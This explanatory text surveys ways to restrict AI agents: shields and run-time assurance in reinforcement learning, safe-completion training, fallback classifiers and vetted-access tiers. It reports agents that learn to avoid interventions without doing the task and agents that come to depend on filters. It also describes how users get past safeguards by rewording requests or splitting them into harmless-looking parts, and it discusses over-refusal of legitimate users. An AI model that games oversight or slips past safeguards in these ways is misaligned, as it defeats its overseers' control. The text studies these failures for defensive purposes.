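Suppose the warehouse robot can steer at 0, 10 or 20 degrees. Only 20 is unsafe, and the shield replaces it with 0. Steering at 0 is worth 4 and steering at 10 is worth 6. The agent currently chooses 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.5. With the shield, the robot steers at 0 with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent's average result is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6.

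In a simple learning method called policy gradient, the agent has a score for each command and chooses commands with higher scores more often. After each attempt, the method raises the score of the credited command if the result was above average and lowers it if the result was below. The average push on a score is

push = probability that the command gets the credit × (its result − average result)

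When the agent commands 20 degrees and the robot steers at 0, the designer can credit either command. The designer can also credit the agent's own command and subtract a penalty, here 1, whenever the shield steps in:

| Command | Own command credited | Executed command credited | Own command credited, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.12 | −0.42 | −0.02 |
| 10° | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| 20° (becomes 0°) | −0.30 | 0 | −0.55 |

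If the executed command gets the credit, the agent attributes every result of commanding 20 degrees to 0 degrees, and the score of the unsafe 20-degree command doesn't change. Crediting the agent's own command avoids this error, but the agent then can't tell 0 from 20, because the shield makes them equivalent. If 0 degrees were the best choice, the agent would also learn to command 20. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without it the robot would hit the shelf. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer the safe command.

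### Full takeover and the smallest correction

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports on 880 agents trained to find out how safety filters, which the paper calls *run time assurance*, affect learning.

They compared two kinds of filter. A *Simplex filter* predicts where the agent's command would take the system. If the predicted state is in a safe set, the command goes through unchanged, and otherwise a backup controller takes over completely. An *active set-invariance filter* makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe, so it is a form of projection. Each filter had an explicit version, which uses a safe set the designer worked out in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe.

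In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the other two, set in two and three dimensions, a spacecraft had to approach another from 100 to 150 metres away and come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

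Some agents trained without a filter, and some of these were penalized for breaking the limits. Others trained with a filter in one of the three ways in the steering example. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination and tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and off. They used PPO, which assumes the agent's current policy chose the recorded actions, and SAC, which can also learn from actions that policy didn't choose. SAC agents hardly ever docked, partly because the rewards had been set with PPO in mind, so the docking results below are for PPO.

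Crediting the executed action badly hurt PPO agents. In the docking tasks, they succeeded at most 3% of the time with the filter on and never with it off. In the pendulum task, they lasted all 200 steps with the filter but averaged only 65 without it. SAC agents learned the pendulum task well when the executed action was credited, so the harm depends on the learning method.

Agents that received credit for their own actions and a penalty for interventions did much better. The table shows their docking success with the filter on and off, and the average number of steps on which they broke a limit with the filter off.

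| Filter in training | 2D: on | 2D: off | 2D: steps over limit | 3D: on | 3D: off | 3D: steps over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 88% | 89% | 1.2 | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| Implicit Simplex | 73% | 46% | 148 | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| Explicit smallest correction | 93% | 80% | 153 | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |
| Implicit smallest correction | 95% | 77% | 156 | 3% | 0% | 78 |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents sometimes come to depend on a filter, and that the explicit Simplex filter, which takes over completely, is the best to train with. They suggest that agents gather more varied experience with it because it doesn't intervene until the last moment. The smallest-correction filter steers the agent away from the boundary early and often. In two dimensions, agents trained with a penalty but no filter broke a limit on about one step per attempt, yet the explicit smallest-correction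 filter changed their commands on 135 steps. Projection was similarly intrusive in the drone benchmark.

Another explanation is the size of the penalties. An intervention subtracted only 0.001 from the reward, while each step above the maximum speed subtracted at least 0.1. Judging by the returns, the explicit Simplex filter often stepped in only after the spacecraft had exceeded the limit, so agents had a strong reason to avoid needing it. An agent with the smallest-correction filter could be corrected about 200 times for a total penalty of 0.2, while docking earned a reward of 1. Like the smallest-correction filter, the implicit Simplex filter kept its agents below the limit, and in two dimensions they too became dependent. The low penalty for corrections may therefore have contributed more to the dependence than the small size of the corrections did.

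An agent can depend on a filter even if its success rate barely drops without it. Agents trained with the explicit Simplex filter but no penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it, but without it they broke a limit on 155 of an average of 230 steps.

The differences in success should also be interpreted cautiously. Hamilton and colleagues report four sets of two-dimensional results for agents that trained with a penalty but no filter. The choice of filter shouldn't have affected this training, yet success with the filter off ranged from 68% to 93%. The implicit smallest-correction filter also seems to have been unsuitable for the three-dimensional task, because even agents that docked 80% of the time without it docked only 3% of the time with it.

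### Blending that grows with the danger

A takeover has another drawback during learning. While the backup controller is in charge, small changes to the agent's command have no effect on what happens, so the agent can't learn from them which direction would be better. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, try to preserve this information by blending. Their system, AutoSafe, takes a weighted average of the agent's action and that of a controller that engineers have designed in advance to keep the system safe. The safe controller's weight, λ, depends on the remaining safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

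λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The sharpness p determines how late the safe controller starts to have an effect. The agent learns its own value of p, between 1 and 25, along with the rest of its behaviour.

| Remaining margin m | λ at p = 1 | λ at p = 5 | λ at p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose p is 5 and the margin is 0.1. If the agent commands 20 degrees and the safe controller commands 0, the robot steers at about 8 degrees. A one-degree change in the agent's command changes the robot's steering by about 0.4 degrees, so the agent still receives a learning signal, though a weaker one. The effect of its random exploration shrinks in the same proportion, so accidental violations are less likely near the edge. At the edge, λ is 1 and the safe controller has full control, so the scheme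 keeps the override and adds milder interventions before it.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of giving the two controllers different targets, using a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to stay within half a metre of the centre of its track. The safe controller always pulled it towards the centre, while the agent's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. The agents learned with either AutoSafe or a Simplex filter.

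With AutoSafe, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller for every target. With the Simplex filter, interventions also became rarer at first, but for the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps and the filter kept intervening. At the same point, errors rose sharply in the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. Task performance fell considerably as the conflict increased. Cao and colleagues suggest that the sudden switches between controllers made the data too irregular for the critic to learn from.

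They also compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Besides balancing the cart-pole, the agents regulated blood glucose, flew a quadrotor to a target and walked a four-legged robot over uneven ground. Higher rewards are better, and the last column gives the reward when the safe controller does everything.

| Task | AutoSafe: reward | AutoSafe: violations | Simplex: reward | Simplex: violations | Safe controller alone: reward |
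|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478 | 0 | 385 | 0 | 304 |
| Glucose | −131 | 0 | −124 | 0 | −130 and −142 |
| Quadrotor | 741 | 0 | 18 | 50 | 10 and 11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,015 | 0 | 1,881 | 0.2 | 1,417 |

The quadrotor provides the clearest evidence for blending. The agent with the Simplex filter learned almost nothing beyond what the safe controller could already do. Changing how early the filter stepped in didn't raise the agent's reward to AutoSafe's level. At the four less cautious settings, the reward was between 14 and 143, compared with 498 to 741 for AutoSafe.

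The results on the other tasks are less clear. In the cart-pole task, intervening earlier raised the Simplex reward from 385 to 431 and made it much more consistent, while AutoSafe scored 469 at the same setting. For the four-legged robot, the difference of 134 is small compared with the standard deviations of 758 and 462, and it reversed at one of the more cautious settings, where Simplex scored 1,970 and AutoSafe 1,479. Simplex did better on glucose by 7 points, but the two systems differed by 12 points even when the safe controller had full control in both, so the 7-point gap may have nothing to do with blending.

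The weight used in blending also has to depend on the danger. AdaLam, a competing method, mixes the same kinds of action but adjusts the weight only to improve task performance. It averaged about 47,000 violations during quadrotor training, almost twenty times as many as an agent with no protection. As its reliance on the safe controller fell, violations rose sharply and the agent learned little more.

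AutoSafe also ran on a physical cart-pole, where it improved over three training runs while staying safe. All the tests used SAC, the method for which Hamilton and colleagues found filters less beneficial. The tests did not compare AutoSafe with a Simplex filter that adds a penalty for each intervention, which Hamilton and colleagues recommended if training has to be safe, so it is unclear how much of AutoSafe's advantage a simple penalty would have matched.

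### Learning from a complete takeover

A designer can also keep the complete takeover but change what the agent learns from it. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery controller takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a safe region and returns control once the robot is stable. The robot's state triggers the takeover, which can last many steps, whereas a shield checks each command.

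During a takeover, the agent's proposals have no effect on the robot. If a method such as PPO treats the recovery controller's actions as the agent's own, its updates are biased. The usual correction weights each action by the agent's probability of choosing it divided by the recovery controller's. This fails if the recovery controller always chooses the same action in a given state, because there is then no spread of probabilities to compare with the agent's.

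Daneshmand and colleagues instead leave these steps out of the update to the agent's choices, but still count the results that follow. If π is the agent's policy and R the total reward of a run, the update follows the average of

(sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps where the agent was in charge) × R

They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how the agent's choices affect the combined system's return. An agent that leaves the safe region can therefore still learn that leaving was a mistake, without receiving credit or blame for what the recovery controller did next.

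In three simulated walking tasks, SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO and matched or exceeded its final reward. In the Ant task, the recovery controller was weak, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached the success threshold in all ten training runs, while five competing methods never reached it. One of the five credited the agent's own proposed actions during takeovers, and another did the same but added a penalty of 1. SafeExplorer succeeded in only two runs when its update included the takeover steps.

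Complete takeovers therefore don't have to stop an agent from learning. The cart-pole agent may have stalled as much because of how its training used the data as because of the hard switch. No experiment has yet compared SafeExplorer with AutoSafe on the same task.

SafeExplorer also trains the agent to imitate the recovery controller, but only in takeovers that ended with the robot back in the safe region. Imitation added about 2,500 to the reward in the Ant task and lowered it slightly in an easier one. Daneshmand and colleagues also tried weighting each recovery action by how much it improved the situation, but the all-or-nothing rule worked better. This shows that a graded signal isn't always better for training, but it isn't evidence against mild interventions, because the rules only determine which actions the agent imitates.

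These results assume that a recovery controller already exists. Each controller in the experiments was trained separately beforehand, and the comparison of falls excludes that stage. The safe region also grew as the agents trained, so their freedom depended on a schedule as well as on their state.

Complete takeovers already had formal support. In 2021, Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed deciding when to intervene based on an action's advantage, which compares its expected result with that of following a reference policy. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, the 2021 team proved that the system is safe with the interventions in place, but trained the agent on the mixed data without correcting the bias. Hamilton and colleagues cite the agent from the same work as an example of one that performs optimally and needs no safety check once deployed. A binary rule can therefore come with formal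 guarantees, and the experiments on blending don't replace them.

### Avoiding intervention without doing the task

An agent penalized only for interventions can learn to avoid them without learning to do its task. The purchasing agent could avoid every intervention by never placing an order. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander. The overseer triggers an emergency stop if the craft descends too quickly near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed.

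The paper explains the result by considering every policy that minimizes interventions. If the overseer stops any action that differs from the best one, only the best policy is left. If the overseer stops only one dangerous manoeuvre, the remaining policies include many that never complete the task, and the interventions give the agent no reason to prefer one over another. The paper therefore calls the overseer that stops every suboptimal action more informative.

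Its remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, starts from an earlier policy that already reflects some information about the task. The agent loses 1 point of reward for each stop and is also penalised for departing from the earlier policy. It therefore tends to keep trying to land while changing the behaviour that led to stops. In the simulated tests, this method did better than training the agent only to avoid stops, especially when the overseer stopped only serious mistakes or reacted late.

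The remedy depends on the earlier policy containing information that the interventions don't provide. An earlier policy that had learned only from interventions succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and further training barely changed that rate. The spacecraft in the docking experiments had a separate reward for reaching their target, so they would have earned nothing by hovering at a safe distance.

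In these tests, simulated experts intervened only with complete stops, so the lander shows a weakness of learning from interventions in general. An agent that received a small penalty for each mild restriction could also avoid the penalties by not finishing the task, if it had no other reason to finish. Milder interventions could even teach the agent less, since a restricted agent may never learn which part of its plan the overseer objected to.

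A graduated scheme adds a risk if the agent can influence how strict it is. AutoSafe's agent learns the sharpness p to maximise its reward, and Cao and colleagues found that p rose as the agent's target moved further from the safe controller's. They regard this as useful, because the safe controller was pulling the cart to the wrong place. But a higher p also makes the safe controller step in later. At the maximum p of 25, the safe controller's weight is only 0.08 when a tenth of the margin is left, so the scheme is almost a hard switch.

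The agent can't remove the override at the edge, and the tests show no sign that it exploited p to behave unsafely. A cautious designer could still set p independently of the agent. Cao and colleagues tried fixed schedules, which performed about as well as a learned p in every task except the quadrotor.

### Agents that have stopped learning

For an agent that is still learning, whether a correction is partial or complete matters less than how training uses it. Blending was clearly better for the quadrotor, but complete takeovers also worked well when training penalized the agent for needing them or left them out of the update.

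The argument that blending helps an agent learn doesn't apply once the agent's parameters stop changing. Its training can't stall or teach it to avoid interventions, so a designer would have to justify blending by its effect on the current task. A language model with fixed parameters can still read that an overseer refused its last request and try something else, but none of these experiments involved that kind of adaptation.

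In a few tests, Hamilton and colleagues added filters to finished PPO agents that had trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. In the two-dimensional docking task, the explicit Simplex filter raised success from 47% to 60%, and the explicit smallest-correction filter raised it from 37% to 61%. Each filter had its own set of agents, and such sets varied widely, so these figures don't show which kind of correction is better.

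An agent trained with a filter can also remain dependent on it after training. If the company later loosens or removes the filter, the agent may still issue commands that were harmless only because the filter corrected them. The company should therefore test the finished agent in simulation with the filter off, and count violations as well as successes.

If the company later trains a new version of the agent on its logs, it will again have to decide how to assign credit, so the logs need to record both the action the agent proposed and the one the overseer allowed.

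## Giving narrower answers instead of refusing

A developer can also train an agent to restrict itself. This is common with language models that answer questions. Such a model affects the world mainly through what people do with its answers, so restricting it means limiting what the answers contain, which is the most literal form of advisory restriction.

For a long time, developers trained their models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. The choice is hard for *dual-use* requests, where the same answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can only make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack, and the wording may not reveal which.

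Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how a model trained to refuse can go wrong. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two questions about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture. Both asked for the same technical figures, but one sounded like an engineering exercise and the other was blunter. The model answered the first in full and refused the second, so a user who was refused could have got the figures by rewording the question.

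GPT-5, which OpenAI trained differently, withheld the figures even from the user with the engineering question. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for the supplier. A middle option is worth having when, as here, a professional loses little from the answer and someone with bad intentions doesn't get the details.

### Training a model to narrow its answers

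OpenAI calls this method safe-completion training. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of good answers to respond in one of three ways. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grading model gives each response a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's content policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean milder violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is

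r = h · s

Suppose an employee of the purchasing company asks how fraudsters get false invoices past an approval process. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, if it is a severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer, if it is a mild violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
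| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The general answer gets a higher reward than the full one if the full one would be a severe violation. But if the violation is mild, the full answer gets the higher reward, because its helpfulness makes up for a small loss of safety. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for maximum helpfulness within the limits of the policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't strictly enforce those limits. The training is stricter when the grader gives mild violations lower safety scores.

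OpenAI also changed the policy itself. Under the old rules on illicit behaviour, the model refused requests that looked too much like requests for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, it considers whether its response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, it may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use. The model should still refuse even general information to a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

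### OpenAI's own comparison

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This second comparison is closer to real use but less controlled, since the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table shows how the safe-completion models differed from the refusal-trained ones:

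| Apparent intent | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | GPT-5 vs o3: safety | GPT-5 vs o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could raise its score from 1 to 2 on the rating scale just by adding safety advice to a bare refusal. On dual-use prompts, where a narrower answer should be most useful, the controlled gain was statistically significant but small.

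The remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the share of all answers that could have led to such harm fell by even more. In the controlled experiment on these prompts, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point without changing safety.

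People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answers judged more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training reduced the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe by a third. GPT-5's share was half of o3's.

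OpenAI evaluated its own method, mostly with its own grading models and against its own policy. The controlled experiment also changed several parts of the training at once, including the kinds of response, the weight given to severity and the credit for useful refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the middle option.

In these experiments, the restriction is part of the model, which itself determines how much information to give in each answer. This requires no extra program at the time of use, but an overseer can't simply switch the restriction off for a trusted user, and if the model misjudges a question, no separate system catches the error.

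### The same task with different intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Korea University, independently tests how well current models do this. It uses 115 sets of seven prompts, 805 in total. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request for the same underlying task, with about the same level of detail, and four paraphrases of the dual-use request.

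This design separates intent from subject matter. In an ordinary prompt set, the malicious prompts may also be more technical, so a model can look sensitive to intent when it is only reacting to technical language. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model was safe on all three versions of a task. Models with similar average safety differed considerably on this stricter measure.

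They tested 20 models and sorted their answers to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Refusals were very rare. The table gives averages across the models:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 21.6% | 52.1% |

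High-level answers were thus unsafe at least as often as direct ones. In the invoice question, for example, a general account of which controls fraudsters exploit contains no instructions, but a dishonest employee could still learn from it where the weak points are. A model could instead treat the question as one about prevention and explain how to verify a supplier's new bank details, which would be more concrete but less useful for fraud.

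The models chose the kind of answer themselves and may have given high-level answers to the more dangerous questions, so the figures don't prove that changing one answer from high-level to direct would leave its risk unchanged. Even so, the figures show that a designer can't treat a lack of detail as evidence of safety. The results by task support this, since models were safe across all three versions more often for plans and procedures than for explanations and troubleshooting.

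For each task, Uppaal and colleagues also compared the answers to five wordings of the dual-use request. All five answers were safe in 53.2% of cases and unsafe in 21.4%. In the remaining 25.4%, safety depended on the wording, so a user could have turned a safe answer into an unsafe one by rephrasing the request. Training a model to give narrower answers hasn't removed the weakness that o3 showed with the pyrotechnic questions.

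To learn why models gave unsafe answers, the researchers showed each model the question again without its earlier answer and asked which response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, which showed they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, more often recognised that it should limit its answer or refuse, even though it had given unsafe detail the first time. A separate check before the answer reaches the user might catch some of these failures, but the study didn't test one.

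When narrower answers were safe, they were still useful. The researchers scored usefulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe answers 0. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. Models could therefore improve most on dual-use prompts by avoiding unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest average across all three intents, at 0.56, compared with 0.42 for all 20 models.

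Language models generated the prompts, and each test was a single exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the tested models, graded the answers. In a check on 120 answers from another model, Sonnet rated answers to dual-use prompts 0.71 points less harmful than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true rates of unsafe answers could be higher than reported. The benchmark also has no pair of models that differ only in safety training, so it can't show whether OpenAI's method caused the models' behaviour.

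### Passing the request to a weaker model

Developers can also restrict answers from outside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that send certain higher-risk requests to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains how the check works for cybersecurity. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request. If it flags something related to cybersecurity, a second language model examines the conversation. The system then combines both results to determine whether to stop the stronger model from answering.

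What happens next depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the rules for Claude Opus 5.5 are:

| Flagged request to Opus 5.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity, such as penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
| A small set of tasks in developing frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
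| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The system blocks the request |

The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. The weaker model then continues answering unless the user switches back. It also has its own safeguards and may refuse. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless.

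Like other handovers to a weaker model, a fallback is close to an override, but for the user it is a middle option because the alternative is no answer. In Anthropic's apps, users who turn off automatic switching get a pause instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use the API get a refusal unless they configure a fallback. The same classifier can therefore serve a binary or a graduated scheme.

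When a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, nobody has to judge whether a particular partial answer is safe, because the weaker model's abilities limit the help the user can receive. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers consistently fired on the cyber capability evaluations, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion depends on the classifiers catching the request, since an unflagged request still reaches the stronger model.

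A less capable model can also behave worse. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations with the fallbacks on and found minor regressions on several measures, because the fallbacks sometimes passed conversations to a less well-aligned model. Anthropic argues that this model is also less able to help with anything harmful. A company that relies on a fallback should test the weaker model's behaviour as well as its abilities.

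Fallback also means false alarms do less harm, so the classifier can be broader. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were very likely harmless. Users whose harmless questions were blocked got an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it updated the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

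Even after the update, dual-use biology questions went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. For a biology researcher, getting a weaker answer to every important question may be little better than a refusal. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic also says it expects high fallback rates for routine cybersecurity work.

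A more specific rule can sometimes avoid blocking legitimate users. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, which attackers often lack. Anthropic accepts that the rule also blocks some people with innocent reasons for examining a compiled program.

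### Scope that depends on the user

A developer that knows who is asking can give different people different answers to the same question. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 to an honest user and causes a loss of 1,000 if the user is malicious. A narrower answer is worth 0.5 and causes a loss of 100, and a refusal is worth 0. The expected values are then:

| User | Probability of misuse | Full answer | Narrower answer | Best response |
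|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted professional | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.49 | Full answer |
| Member of the public | 1 in 500 | −1.00 | 0.30 | Narrower answer |
| Holder of a suspicious account | 1 in 50 | −19.02 | −1.51 | Refusal |

Anthropic applies this idea by offering one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. When it launched in September 2026, Anthropic was already relaxing the biology safeguards for verified users and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. Vetting users outside the conversation makes sense because the model is a poor judge of credentials. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

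OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, which has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen other users' cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

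OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced cybersecurity requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. For these requests, nearly all the restriction therefore came from the model itself rather than the filters, and OpenAI had to train another model to remove it. The measure counts only completed requests, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol gave useful partial help.

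OpenAI combined the two kinds of restriction in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users its systems flag as high-risk. The stricter behavior is trained into the model, but a system outside the model triggers it. This overcomes one drawback of trained restrictions, since the overseer can tighten the scope without training a new model.

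OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber help first, with users of Daybreak Blue to follow. The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, Fortune (2026) reported.

These schemes set different limits for different users, but each user's limit may stay fixed unless it also depends on the request or recent behaviour, as it can for a flagged account. Vetting also excludes people who haven't applied or can't prove what they do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

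A vetted user can also turn malicious or lose control of an account, so OpenAI checks Daybreak users' identities, monitors their use and requires legal statements from them. Since September 2026 it has also required individuals to log in with a physical security key. When OpenAI published *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, so these checks have to work at scale.

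### Harmless answers that add up

The main objection to narrower answers is that a user can combine them. Suppose a harmful plan needs five pieces of information, each harmless without the others. An overseer that judges every answer separately will give each one a perfect safety score and release all five. The risk builds up over the conversation, as it does when a robot takes a series of small permitted risks.

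Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often begin with a legitimate-sounding general discussion and then push the model towards operational detail. Safe-completion training doesn't address this directly, because its reward depends on one prompt and one final response. OpenAI's evaluation also graded each answer separately, and *OpenSafeIntent* contains only single exchanges.

A binary scheme has the same weakness, since a user can get full answers to five questions that each look innocent. Narrower answers make it worse when they replace refusals, because an attacker gains a piece of information, but reduce it when they leave out details the model used to give, as with the first pyrotechnic question. The overall effect depends on how many questions of each kind attackers ask, which the average safety of single answers doesn't measure.

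An overseer can keep a record of earlier requests to catch users who split a task into smaller questions. Anthropic's checks include earlier messages and files, and after a fallback the weaker model normally handles the rest of the conversation. This stops a user from getting one piece from the weaker model and the next from the stronger one, unless the user switches back and avoids the classifier. OpenAI says its safeguards have become better at using context from several conversations, and its monitoring considers more context for high-risk users. But a patient attacker can still spread questions over several accounts or ask models from different companies.

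Another response is to use a broad classifier that restricts more than the clearly dangerous requests. It is more likely to flag some of the five innocent-looking questions, and having the weaker model answer those limits what the user can learn. But many honest users also get the weaker model. Anthropic's early biology safeguards were broad in this way, and the later update narrowed them to help those users.

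Narrower answers and refusals should both be judged by whether an attacker can complete a whole harmful task. Anthropic comes close to this with an internal test in which another language model acts as the attacker. The attacker may call the protected model up to 400 times and return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards block it. A program then checks whether the attacker has achieved its goal in a closed environment. Because the attacker could split a task into innocent-looking parts, the test can expose failures that grading single answers would miss.

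Anthropic found no evidence of a critical method for getting around Fable 5.1's safeguards, meaning one that is easy to find and use and gives broad access to dangerous help. It doesn't expect the safeguards to be perfect, and a test with one attacking model doesn't show how they would hold up against a group of people who share what they learn. A fair comparison would give the same attacker two versions of a model, one that gives narrower answers and one that refuses, and measure how many tasks the attacker completed and how much help honest users received with each.

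## Limiting the advice that reaches a human decision-maker

Developers narrow a language model's answers mainly to keep dangerous details from some users. An overseer can also limit advice for the benefit of the person who receives it. In this arrangement, an AI agent advises, a person decides, and the overseer controls when the advice appears and how specific it is.

### How good advice can do harm

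Suppose the purchasing company lets the buyer decide on every order and uses the agent only as an adviser. Over a year, the two disagree about 100 orders, and the agent is right about 60 of them. A buyer who always followed the agent would correct 60 mistakes and make 40 new ones, a net gain of 20 good decisions. But if the buyer follows only 18 of the 60 good recommendations and 24 of the 40 bad ones, he corrects 18 mistakes and makes 24 new ones, so the company ends up with six more bad decisions than it would have had without the agent.

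Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found in data from an earlier experiment that people both followed bad advice and neglected good advice. Participants estimated the risk that a criminal defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, or about 12% of all cases, the person made the estimate worse after seeing the advice. Participants also remained far less accurate than the algorithm, although they could have matched it by copying its estimates.

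### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen tested whether a program could learn when to show the algorithm's estimate. They trained it on 6,250 estimates from 250 people, each labelled by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person. The program takes the defendant's case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate as input, and shows the advice only if it is likely to improve on the person's estimate.

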